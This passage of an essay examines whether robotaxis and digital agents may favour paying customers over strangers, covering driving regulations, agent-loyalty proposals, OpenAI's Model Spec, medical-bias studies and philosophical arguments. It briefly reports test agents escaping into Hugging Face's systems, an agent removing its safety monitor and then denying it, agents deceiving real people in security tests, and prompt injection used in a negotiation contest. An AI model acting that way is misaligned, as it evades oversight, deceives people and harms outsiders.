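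Much would depend on what an "increase" is measured against. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 cyclists a year, a robotaxi fleet with equal weights would injure 20, and a fleet that favours its passengers would injure 30. The second fleet would injure 70% fewer cyclists than human drivers do, but 50% more than the first fleet. The draft doesn't specify which comparison to make. It also rejects a numerical safety target for now, partly because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to provide reliable figures.

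The new UN regulation on automated driving will apply in many more countries if it takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum on vehicle standards had approved it in June. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. According to the UK government, it requires a self-driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That standard doesn't settle how a car should divide the remaining risk between its passengers and everyone else.

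An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping is more specific about emergencies. Hölzer explains that a car may swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users. It also may not hit anyone in its new path or force a car in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. In the earlier taxi example, swerving exposed the cyclist to a 3 in 1,000 risk that braking would have avoided, so the taxi would almost certainly have to brake, whatever weight its software gave the passenger. Hölzer thinks braking should be the default in crashes generally, because a car can seldom predict the results of a swerve well enough to justify it.

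| Rule | Favouring passengers over outsiders | Ranking people by personal traits |
|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 | People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Forbidden |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e, 2021 | Silent | Forbidden when lives conflict |
| German decree, 2022 | Forbidden when lives conflict | Left to the Act |
| EU regulation, 2022 | Forbidden when lives are at risk | Forbidden when lives conflict |
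| British draft principles, 2026 | No express ban, but no group may face a disproportionate increase in risk | No express ban |
| UN regulation on automated driving, 2026 | Not settled by its general safety standard | Not settled by its general safety standard |

American rules give people outside the car less protection. Arizona, where Waymo runs taxis in Phoenix, requires that if a driverless car's system fails, the car must reach a "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces the risk of a crash. The statute doesn't specify whether risk to passengers or to people outside matters more.

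### Is payment a personal characteristic?

None of the German, EU or British provisions mentions payment. A court that looked to the purpose of the German ban on personal characteristics would probably apply it to payment, because the ban exists to stop software from treating one life as worth more than another, and a weight based on payment does that. A company could argue that the ban doesn't cover a subscription, which is part of a contract and can change overnight, unlike a person's age. The commission's own examples are also all traits of a person's body or mind.

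The answer matters less for passengers, because the German decree and the EU regulation don't allow a car to put any passenger's life ahead of a cyclist's, even a premium passenger's. It matters more in the earlier case of the two cyclists, only one of whom subscribes to the taxi company's service. Both are outside the car, so the ban on favouring occupants doesn't protect the non-subscriber, who would have to rely on the ban on using personal characteristics.

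Other rules could unintentionally protect a cyclist outside the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* entry describes a proposal to define "other road user", for the UN rules, as anyone or anything using a public road, including children and animals. A cyclist would qualify whether or not she had ever paid a taxi company. But the definition alone wouldn't stop a company from ranking some road users above others.

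Payment is also easier to identify than the traits these rules name. Hölzer points out that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and sometimes miscount the people in front of them. For now, this makes a ban on ranking pedestrians by age easy to obey. But a taxi company already knows which plan its passenger has, and its app could reveal that a subscriber is nearby, so a ranking based on payment may be one of the easiest to build.

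### Faster driving for those who want it

Many journeys involve a trade-off between the passenger's time and other people's safety, though most involve no choice between lives. Some companies let the customer influence this trade-off. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver must still supervise, offers several driving styles, including "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the standard setting. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator said it was asking Tesla for more information about Mad Max, and that the human driver remained responsible for obeying traffic laws.

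A faster driving mode can have the same effect as lowering the weight on harm, even if it doesn't change that weight. Geisslinger's planner adds a penalty for lost time to a penalty for risk. Leaving comfort aside, doubling the weight on time leads to the same choices as halving the weight on everyone's injuries. Suppose overtaking a cyclist would add 3 points of risk and save 2 points of time, so the car waits. If the customer picks a mode that counts time double, the saving becomes 4 points and the car overtakes.

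The passenger's own safety also counts for less in this mode, so the company isn't putting her life ahead of the cyclist's, and the German decree might not apply. But the passenger chose the risk and saves time by taking it, while the cyclist had no choice, saves no time, and would probably be hurt worse in a crash.

Speed limits and other traffic laws restrict such modes, and a maximum acceptable risk that customers can't change could restrict them further. That limit might be tight, because by the American figures Goodall cites for the value of time and of a life, saving a passenger three minutes justifies at most a 1 in 14 million chance of a death. Within the limit, a company could let customers choose faster acceleration on an empty road or a more direct route. A customer in a hurry may value her time far above the average, but this doesn't reduce the value of the cyclist's life.

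Considerate driving may not slow passengers much. In one simulated left turn in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the egoistic car pulled out ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it to pass. Across all 547 scenarios at that type of junction, the collective car covered only about 1% less distance on average. When merging, it sometimes got further than the egoistic car because it moved into narrower gaps if it estimated that other drivers could easily predict its actions.

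### When someone blocks the car

A cautious car can also leave its passenger vulnerable. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo taxi and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited for them to move. A human driver might have edged forward, reversed or shouted at them. The men were able to trap her because the car would not hit a pedestrian, a precaution that normally protects people.

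Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that more people will exploit this caution as they learn that the cars always give way. Pedestrians would cross in the middle of a block, cyclists would merge without looking, and delivery drivers would double-park in front of robotaxis. Each delay would be short, but the delays would add up. Geisslinger and colleagues had the same worry, and hoped to discourage such behavior by giving less weight to people who cause danger.

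Driving at people who block a taxi might discourage some of them, but it would be a poor way to deal with the problem. Suppose staying put gives the passenger a 1 in 500 risk of serious injury from the men outside, while driving at them has a 1 in 50 chance of seriously injuring one of them. If everyone's injuries count equally, the car should stay. Even if the men's injuries counted for half because they had caused the problem, driving at them would still be five times worse. A car that inched forward at everyone in its way would also endanger people who had fallen or hadn't heard it coming.

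Reversing down an empty street might carry a risk of only 1 in 10,000. That would be much better for the passenger than staying, and much better for the men than being run over. The company could also keep the doors locked, connect her to staff and call the police. If the company is a common carrier, its higher duty to passengers is a good reason to provide these protections to all of them, whatever plan they are on.

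## What are digital agents told to do about outsiders, and what do they do?

A robotaxi should brake for a stranger even when its passenger is in a hurry. Digital agents are harder to judge because many of them are meant to take sides, such as when haggling over a used car. Most proposals for regulating them would make them more loyal to their users and do little for anyone else. OpenAI's published rules for its models cover outsiders, but they leave open how much an outsider's losses should count against a user's gains.

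### The case for a loyal agent

A woman selling her house doesn't want her estate agent to tell buyers that she would accept $20,000 less. If he cared equally about both sides, she would need a second agent to protect her from the first. The same is true of software that bargains or shops for her. It may also have access to her bank details, medical records and messages, so it could do her a lot of damage if it were disloyal.

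*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief published in August (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), argues that companies that develop or deploy agents should be fiduciaries, meaning that the law would require them to put their users' interests first. Its main example is Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which uses a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy products. Customers cannot tell how it weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether Amazon's advertising deals affect its choices. The brief argues that telling customers about these conflicts wouldn't be enough, because they never see the options the agent rejected.

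Companies would owe this duty to their users, within the tasks those users delegate. But in the brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues also propose that governments be able to identify agents, trace their actions across platforms and assign liability when they cause harm. The proposal is meant to protect consumers, though it might help outsiders even more, because a user knows which agent she chose, while a company whose website slows under a flood of queries often doesn't know whose agent sent them.

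*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a US senator's discussion draft from June, proposes a federal version of the duty. It would give people a right to use an agent of their choice on any online platform with more than 50 million American customers. The company offering the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. Its agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user any reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Users could not sign these protections away.

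Large platforms also get some protection. They could cut off an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", and charge a reasonable fee once an agent's requests passed a certain volume. Other outsiders get very little. Agents would have to keep records of their actions for the user to see. Only users, platforms and agents could file complaints under the draft's procedure, and fines would depend partly on how many users a violation affected. One clause requires an agent to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, but doesn't specify towards whom. A small seller misled by someone's agent could argue that this clause protects her, but almost all the text around it concerns the user, so she would probably do better with an ordinary fraud claim.

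*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues for "agent advocates", which users control themselves. It warns that if the companies that dominate search, shopping and communication also control people's agents, they will watch their users more closely and make it harder to leave. Agent advocates would require public access to computing power and capable models that the platforms don't own, open technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. The standards would cover safety as well as compatibility, which might help outsiders. But user control could hurt outsiders, because a platform can switch off an agent it runs if the agent misbehaves, while an agent on somebody's own computer may keep running until its owner stops it.

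All three proposals address a real problem, since an agent that secretly works for its maker is no use to its user and no safer for strangers. But an agent could pass all of their loyalty tests and still treat strangers badly.

### Where a lawyer's loyalty ends

Lawyers have long argued about this kind of loyalty. Lord Brougham, defending Queen Caroline in 1820, told the House of Lords that an advocate knows only one person in the world, his client. Modern rules don't go nearly that far, but the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, allow a lawyer to keep her client's lowest price secret. She may usually even say that an offer is too low when her client would accept it, because negotiators don't ordinarily take such statements as fact.

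A lawyer may not lie about a material fact, such as whether the car her client is selling has been in a crash. She also may not help her client commit fraud, or use tactics that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone else. These limits apply regardless of her fee. By the same standard, an agent selling the car could hide its user's lowest price, point out the car's good features and walk away from a poor offer, but it could not invent a rival buyer or a clean repair history, whether its user was on a free or paid plan.

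The lawyer's rules are less helpful when the other side is in physical danger. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), David Spaulding had sued over a car crash. A doctor working for the defence found a dangerous bulge in his aorta, which his own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers kept quiet, and Spaulding settled for $6,500. Minnesota's highest court upheld a decision to cancel the settlement, mainly because Spaulding had been a minor when a judge approved it. But the court accepted that the lawyers might have had no duty to tell him of the danger. Today's Model Rules permit a lawyer to reveal a client's secret to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but don't require it.

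That is a low standard to copy. It makes more sense in a courtroom, where the other side usually has a lawyer and a judge is watching, than on the internet, where an agent can harm somebody who doesn't know it exists. The ban on fraud is a good limit for people bargaining with each other, but people outside the bargain need more protection.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It published the latest version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the previous one and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. As OpenAI (2025) described it, a model that receives conflicting instructions should rank them in this order:

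1. Root rules, which come only from the Spec and which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which OpenAI can vary between products or kinds of user.
3. Instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models.
4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, which context alone can override, such as a request to talk like a pirate.

Outsiders have no place in this order, so a web page or an email has no authority unless someone in the list gives it some. This protects users, because a criminal could otherwise hide an instruction in a web page and have the agent forward a user's private emails. It also means that a website owner who asks agents to slow down is only making a request. OpenAI tells its models to consider the likely preferences of third parties when they interpret an instruction, so her request can affect what the agent takes its user to mean, but she can't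 overrule the user.

The Spec gives a subscriber's instructions the same authority as a free user's, though it ranks developers, who are also OpenAI's customers, above both. It also forbids models to pursue "revenue or upsell" for OpenAI as a goal. In its example, a free user who is short of money asks about upgrading, mostly for coding hints and help with emails, and the model should tell him that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this rule as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit instead of revenue.

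The revenue rule covers money for OpenAI and other model companies, not for developers. In another of the Spec's examples, a shop tells its agent to steer customers towards the shop's own products, and the agent should obey. So a developer could tell its agent to answer premium customers first without breaking the rule. The rule also bars models from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". A model can refuse to help a user cheat someone, but shouldn't report the user on its own initiative. OpenAI separately monitors how its models are used, and may go to the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

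The most useful rule for outsiders is that the model should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. Side effects include sending emails, deleting files and changing other people's documents. The model should also favour methods that are minimally disruptive "to the user, as well as non-users". This works well when one method is better for everybody. For example, archiving old emails instead of deleting them protects the user and anyone who may later need a copy.

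The rule works less well when the two groups' interests conflict. Suppose an agent is watching the price of a hotel room. Checking every second instead of every hour would save its user $1 but cost the hotel's website $4. The agent would check hourly only if it gave the website's costs more than a quarter of the weight it gave its user's savings. The rule mentions both groups but doesn't set a weight for either. A developer could reasonably read "as well as" to mean that they count equally, or only that the agent shouldn't ignore non-users entirely.

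Rules about physical injury are easier to interpret. OpenAI described its root rules as mostly prohibitions, which require models to avoid catastrophic risks, direct physical harm to people and breaking the law. No user can buy an exemption from them. Smaller harms, such as a slower website or a lost booking, are harder to judge, and digital agents are likely to cause these most often.

### What changed in October 2026

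OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes considering the circumstances of "those affected". Both phrases are broad enough to include people who aren't users. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and by that it means the intent of the people giving instructions.

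One of the changes could weaken outsiders' position. OpenAI moved the side-effects rule from the root level to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz cites an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that this made no practical difference, given what users could already authorise, but he was still sad to see it. His regret seems justified, because the rule protects both users and outsiders, and only users can waive it. A user can give up his own protection by telling an agent to delete his files without asking, but he can also give up other people's by telling it not to worry about disrupting their websites.

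The change is probably less serious than it looks. A user still can't authorise a crime or cross the Spec's red lines, which are unchanged. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI also kept one part of the side-effects rule at the root level: models should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. This matters to outsiders such as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because OpenAI's test agents escaped and broke into its systems.

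OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a better rule about non-users would help only if the models obeyed it. According to Constantin, the company had disclosed only a week before the new version came out that an agent of its own got rid of a monitor meant to keep it safe, and later denied it.

### An account with four parties

The Spec ranks people by the authority of their instructions, but an agent also affects people who never instruct it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a Google DeepMind report (Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), includes them in its account of alignment, the task of making an AI system act as it should. It treats alignment as a relationship among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. Under this view, the assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense.

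An assistant that steers its user towards the developer's own products favours the developer over the user, which Stanford's brief and Warner's draft are meant to prevent. An assistant that floods a website to save its user a dollar favours the user over society, and making it more loyal to the user would make this worse. On this account, an agent can be misaligned even when it does exactly what its user wants, a clear advantage over judging it by obedience alone.

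The account is more useful for finding unfair treatment than for measuring it, because people can disagree about what "disproportionately" means. Someone who thinks that paying entitles customers to extra protection could call it proportionate to give their injuries twice the weight of other people's. "Society" is also a very broad category. It includes both a seller bargaining with the agent and a cyclist in the next lane, although only the seller has agreed to deal with the agent and can refuse its offer. And because the account treats the user as a single party, it doesn't directly address an assistant that favors premium users over free ones.

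### Richer patients get more scans

Some of the best evidence about how models treat richer and poorer people comes from medicine. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions with the same medical facts. One version had no personal details, and the others had labels such as "high income", "Black" or "unhoused". The models gave more than 1.7 million answers in total.

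The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI significantly more often for patients labelled high-income. They often suggested basic tests or no further tests for patients labelled low- or middle-income. An extra scan isn't always good for a patient, since it can involve radiation or find something harmless that leads to needless surgery. But income doesn't change whether a headache calls for a scan, so at least one group was getting worse advice.

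Omar and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave ten models 1,000 cases of acute pain. The models rated patients labelled low-income or unemployed as higher risks, yet recommended opioids for them less often. They also rated patients labelled unhoused as high risks, but those patients often got more or stronger opioid recommendations. The models seem to have picked up several associations from their training data, some of which conflict, rather than a simple rule that poorer people get less of everything.

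A hospital might have a legitimate reason to give its model a patient's insurance details, such as finding a treatment he can afford. But it would be better for the model to recommend the right scan first and then look for a way to pay for it, much as American emergency rooms must examine patients before asking how they will pay. Otherwise the doctor may never learn that the patient needed the scan.

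These experiments show that a few words about money can change how a model treats someone in a medical emergency. They don't show models putting customers ahead of strangers, because none of the patients had paid the AI company and the advice concerned their own care. In the 2026 shopping experiments described earlier, where much less was at stake, agents similarly steered users who seemed wealthier to more expensive products. An agent that can see its user's subscription plan has the same kind of cue about money.

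### Bargaining with a better agent

In Anthropic's office market, people with stronger agents got better prices, and people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. Tactics can matter too. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) had models trade goods, split money and haggle over prices. A model could improve its payoff by 20% against standard GPT-4 by pretending to be desolate and desperate.

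A lawyer would have to be careful with that trick. She may exaggerate how unhappy her client is with an offer, but if she falsely says that he will lose his home without a better one, she is probably lying about a material fact. An agent that discovers the trick by itself may tell such a lie without its user knowing about it or asking for it.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. But warm agents did better on all the main measures, which suggests that an agent can serve its user well without bullying the other side. Some competitors also used prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message to take control of the agent that reads it. This is closer to theft than to bargaining,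 and being free to refuse a deal is little protection against it.

Taking a user's side in a bargain is easiest to defend when the other side can have its own agent. That defence weakens as the gap between the agents grows, particularly if one side can't afford a good agent and can't tell that it is losing.

### Sending the bill to somebody else's website

Automated visitors can cost a website money even if they never make a deal with it. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, and blamed programs that collect material for AI models. Bots accounted for 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Their visits are more expensive because human readers tend to visit popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them, while bots also read obscure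 pages that have to come from its main data centres.

Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. In May 2024 a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of its files, which cost it more than $5,000. When it later blocked AI crawlers, its daily traffic fell by about three-quarters.

Most of these crawlers were collecting data for AI companies rather than acting for a customer, so the figures don't measure what personal agents cost websites. But both problems arise because whoever sends the program gets the benefit while the website pays for the visit. A person comparing hotel prices by hand gets bored after a few pages, but an agent can check thousands, and its user has no reason to stop it if the checks are free.

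Warner's draft would let large platforms recover some of this money by charging fees proportionate to the cost and risk of giving agents access. It wouldn't give smaller sites the same right, but it wouldn't require them to admit agents either. They would have to keep blocking unwanted agents themselves, which is difficult when an agent uses an ordinary browser and looks like a human customer.

Genasci Smith and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 cases, including attempts to deceive real people. In October 2026 the institute reported that telling a model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked, although newer models attacked less. No customer had paid for these attacks, so an agent can evidently disregard a stranger even when nobody has ranked the stranger below a customer. Even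 if a company's written rules give customers and strangers equal weight, its agents may not treat them equally.

### Booking bots

Ticket brokers were using software to get ahead of other customers long before AI agents could book a restaurant. Congress responded with the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (the BOTS Act). For public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, it bans getting round the controls a ticket seller uses to limit purchases or keep an online queue in order. It also bans anyone from selling tickets obtained this way if they took part in getting round the controls or should have known about it.

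In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, under the Act. It alleged that the company and its affiliates had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy at least 379,776 tickets in about a year, for nearly $57 million. They allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas, which had a limit of six per customer.

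For restaurants, New York has instead barred reservation services, since February 2025, from listing or selling a restaurant's tables without a written agreement with it. Florida and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws make it harder to profit from hoarding tables, but they don't stop a diner's own agent from booking one very quickly.

| What the agent does | BOTS Act, for tickets | New York law, for restaurants |
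|---|---|---|
| Books a place for its user the moment it becomes free, within the seller's rules | Legal | Legal |
| Gets round a purchase limit or online queue for its own user | Illegal | Not covered |
| Supplies a service that sells places without the venue's agreement | Illegal if it got round the seller's controls | Illegal |

The subscriber who wants a restaurant table for four on Saturday belongs in the first row. His agent isn't cheating anybody, and it would hardly matter if he were the only person using one. But suppose 100 people want one of 10 tables. Without agents, each has a 10% chance. If 10 of them pay $20 a month for agents that book instantly, those 10 get all the tables, leaving none for the other 90. If all 100 subscribe, each again has a 10% chance, but together they pay $2,000 a month.

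In Chao and Wilson's electricity example, selling priority sent power to the people who would lose most without it, and a refund could leave everyone better off. With restaurant bookings, the fastest agent gets the table even if its user only mildly wants the booking, and the subscription fees go to AI companies instead of the restaurant or the diners who miss out. If the restaurant released its tables by lottery, with one entry per person, speed would no longer be an advantage.

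Losing a place can be much more serious than missing dinner. British learner drivers have had to wait several months for a driving test, partly because resellers used software to grab the available slots. A weekday test officially costs £62, but some learners paid resellers as much as £500. A learner who couldn't afford that might have to turn down a job that involved driving. In November 2025 the government announced that only learners would be able to book and manage their tests, which would exclude driving instructors as well as resellers.

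## Can a duty to customers outweigh a duty not to harm strangers?

A learner driver who pays a reseller £500 for a test slot makes somebody else wait longer. A robotaxi that swerves to protect its passenger may seriously injure a cyclist. Either seller could argue that it owes its customers more than it owes other people. Philosophers call such a duty a special obligation, one owed only to certain people because of a promise, contract or relationship. We owe natural duties, such as the duty not to injure people, to everyone. The robotaxi company's argument works only if its special obligation to a customer can outweigh its natural duty to a stranger.

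### What a contract can promise

The simplest argument for putting customers first begins with the fare:

1. The company has promised to carry its passenger safely.
2. It has made no such promise to the cyclist.
3. It therefore owes the passenger more than it owes the cyclist.
4. So its car may count harm to the passenger for more.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, some philosophers doubt that people owe anything extra to relatives or fellow citizens they never chose, but even these sceptics accept obligations that come from promises and contracts. The fourth step doesn't follow. A company can do more for its passenger by maintaining the seat belts, driving smoothly and calling an ambulance if she falls ill, and none of this requires it to give less weight to a cyclist's injuries. Riedl and Desai note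 that a loyal agent gives its principal all the benefits of its actions, but that doesn't entitle the agent to impose the harms on everybody else.

The cyclist has an argument of her own:

1. The company owed her care before it sold a single ride.
2. Only she can release the company from that duty.
3. She hasn't agreed to anything.
4. So a contract between the company and its passenger leaves the duty as strong as it was.

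A company can promise its customers only what it has a right to give. A taxi company can promise its cars, staff and money, but it has no right to trade away a cyclist's safety. The best objection is that private agreements often leave outsiders worse off. If a man promises his spare room to a friend, a stranger who needed it has to sleep elsewhere. But the man was free to lend the room to either of them, and he couldn't have promised his neighbour's spare room.

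A defender could also point out that the duty of care isn't absolute. Every car puts cyclists at some risk, and a promise might affect how much risk is reasonable. But promises don't usually give people the right to put others at more risk. A man who has promised to get his friend to the airport by nine has no more right to speed past a school than anyone else. In *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008) argue that only relationships that respect certain moral limits create special responsibilities. On a view like theirs, a promise to endanger cyclists wouldn't create any obligation to weigh against the cyclists' safety.

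### The people left out

Scheffler (1995), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, describes a broader complaint on behalf of outsiders, which he calls the distributive objection. Three people, A, B and C, owe one another the same. A and B then join a group whose members must put each other first. C now has a weaker claim on A and B than before, although their claims on him haven't changed. A and B already enjoy whatever the group offers its members, and now they also get priority over C. According to the objection, missing out on the first advantage is no reason for C to lose the second as well.

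Scheffler explains that the objection applies to contracts as well as to families and nations, and that it is stronger if A and B are richer than C. It still applies if C and other poor people form their own group, because the rich would still be putting each other first. A premium taxi passenger already gets a faster pickup. If her plan also gave her injuries more weight, she would gain a second advantage by putting more risk on a cyclist, who may be cycling because she can't afford taxis. Selling a cheaper plan to poorer riders wouldn't solve this problem.

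Defenders of special obligations often reply that owing some people more doesn't have to mean owing others less. A woman who has a child takes on new duties to the child and still owes strangers whatever she owed them before. This reply works as long as she has enough time and money for both. But it doesn't justify giving more weight to harm to a passenger than to harm to a cyclist, because giving the passenger's harm more weight is the same as giving the cyclist's less.

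Scheffler thinks most people believe both in equality and in owing more to those close to them, and that these beliefs really conflict. He doesn't conclude that special obligations are an illusion. He developed the objection to them mainly for duties to help, but if it is hard to explain why A should help B before C, it must be harder to explain why A may injure C for B's sake.

### Friends, bodyguards and frightened passengers

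Some people think a person may occasionally do just that for someone close to them. Scheffler reports, as a controversial view, that a man might be allowed to harm a stranger to get something his child badly needs, even though he couldn't do the same for another stranger. The argument for extending this partiality to AI agents goes as follows:

1. A friend, a parent or a bodyguard may put one person's safety first.
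2. An agent working for a customer is in a similar position.
3. So the agent may put its customer's safety first.

The first premise is true only within limits. A bodyguard may step in front of his client or shoot a gunman who is about to kill her, but he may not use a passer-by as a shield. The best case for partiality is another of Scheffler's examples, in which a runaway trolley is approaching a fork with the driver's brother on one branch and a stranger on the other. Many people would say the driver should spare his brother. The driver is bound to hit one of them, and the harm is equal either way, whereas the two risks in the earlier taxi example are far from equal.

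The second premise is weaker. Friendship and family life are among the best things people have, and they might be impossible if nobody could put friends and relatives first. Newey (2022), in *Fairness and close personal relationships*, argues that such relationships can create claims of fairness. A taxi ride doesn't depend on partiality. It is just as useful if the car is programmed to give everyone's injuries equal weight, and the company would sell the same ride to anybody.

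The bodyguard comparison is harder for people who side with the cyclist to answer, because a bodyguard also serves a paying client he may barely know. But clients pay him largely for his willingness to get hurt. A robotaxi has no body to risk in the same way, so when it protects its passenger by endangering a cyclist, the cyclist bears the danger instead of the protector.

An agent's choice to protect its passenger isn't justified just because she would do the same if she grabbed the wheel in terror. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, distinguishes justifying an act, which means accepting that it was permissible, from excusing it, which means accepting that this person, under this pressure, couldn't fairly be expected to do better. He describes a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, leaving it to roll towards a crowd of pedestrians. The court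 excused him, but that gave nobody a right to abandon moving cabs. The frightened passenger has a similar excuse, but it doesn't cover an engineer who sets a harm weight without being under that pressure.

### One battery and two swimmers

The last argument for customers depends on the payment itself:

1. The customer has paid for protection and the stranger hasn't.
2. People are entitled to what they have paid for.
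3. So the customer should get protection first.

Suppose a company sells a coastal rescue service. A current is dragging two swimmers out to sea, a woman who subscribes and a man who doesn't. They are equally likely to drown, and the company's drone has only enough battery to reach one of them.

The argument is fairly good here. The company didn't create the current, and without subscribers there might be no drone. Newey describes an influential view on which fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong the claims are. The woman's contract gives her a claim on the drone that the man lacks. A public lifeguard with the same choice would have no such reason to prefer her and might as well toss a coin.

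The argument weakens if the man needs help more. Suppose that without the float he has an 80% chance of drowning and she has a 20% chance, and that either would certainly survive with it. Over 100 such emergencies, always helping the subscriber would save 20 people, while always helping the person in greater danger would save 80. *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off* describes the Competing Claims View, on which the strength of a person's claim depends on how much she stands to gain and how badly off she is compared with others, not on whether she has paid. The company could reduce the conflict by promising subscribers priority only when the danger is roughly equal, though some of them would surely question whether the service was still worth the price.

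Leaving the man to drown would be much harder to defend if no subscriber were in danger. The company could rescue him and bill him afterward, as South Fulton's fire department eventually did for people without a subscription.

Now suppose the man is safe on a narrow ledge, and the woman will drown unless the drone reaches her. The only route to her passes through a gap where the drone would hit the man and break his spine. The drone must not go, even though this time only the woman needs rescuing.

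The philosopher Philippa Foot used a similar pair of cases in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). Rescuers hurrying to save five people from drowning may drive past one other person who needs help, but they may not drive over somebody trapped on the road. People's right not to be harmed is stronger than their right to be helped. In Foot's example, even saving five lives doesn't justify running over one person, so it would be strange if a subscription could justify injuring the man on the ledge.

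James Rachels challenged this distinction in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). He compared two men who would each inherit money if a young cousin died. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, finds the boy already drowning and watches. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. The drone company might then argue that, since it may leave the man to drown for its subscriber's sake, it may also injure him for her sake. But if the two are equivalent, one could equally start from the view that the company may not injure him for her sake, and conclude that perhaps it shouldn't let payment decide whom it leaves in the water either.

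Rachels's example also gives both men the same murderous motive, which may hide a difference between killing and letting die that matters when motives are ordinary. Most people who buy a holiday instead of giving the money to famine relief don't think they have killed anyone, and that seems to be more than an excuse.

Some cases are hard to classify as either harming someone or failing to help them. Suppose the man has already caught the float, and the drone pulls it away from him to take to the subscriber. The company could call this withdrawing its help. But he may have stopped swimming towards the rocks because he had the float, in which case the drone has left him worse off than if it had never come. Or suppose the town dismissed its lifeguards because the company had offered to cover the whole beach. Ignoring non-subscribers would then look much more like harming them.

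The distinction can also be hard to apply to the taxi. If a truck is about to hit it, swerving into the cyclist means harming her to save the passenger from a danger the taxi didn't create. If the taxi was going too fast, the company will have harmed somebody whichever way the taxi steers, and it has a duty to both people not to harm them. This case is closer to the runaway trolley, but it still gives the company no reason to choose the greater risk.

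### Sharing out danger fairly

A car imposes some risk on cyclists even when nobody has to choose between two victims. Fletcher's account of tort law starts from the idea that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security. Two planes flying near each other create similar risks for each other, so a pilot should have to pay for a collision only if that pilot flew carelessly. But a house poses no danger to a plane flying over it, so if the plane crashes into the house, Fletcher thinks the people inside should get compensation even if the pilot was careful.

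A heavy taxi and a bicycle are more like the plane and the house, because the cyclist doesn't pose a comparable danger to the taxi's passenger. If the taxi's software favours its passenger, the risk becomes even more one-sided.

The unfairness would disappear if everyone spent equal time in taxis and on bicycles, but so would the reason for favouring passengers. In the earlier example, braking exposes the passenger to a 1 in 1,000 risk and swerving exposes the cyclist to a 3 in 1,000 risk. Suppose a woman is the passenger in a share *r* of these encounters and the cyclist in the rest. Her average risk per 1,000 encounters is *r* if cars always brake and 3(1 − *r*) if they always swerve. Swerving is better for her only if

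$$3(1-r)<r, \quad\text{so}\quad r>\tfrac{3}{4}$$

She would gain from the rule only if she were the passenger more than three-quarters of the time. If she were the passenger half the time, she would be three times as likely to get hurt as if cars always braked.

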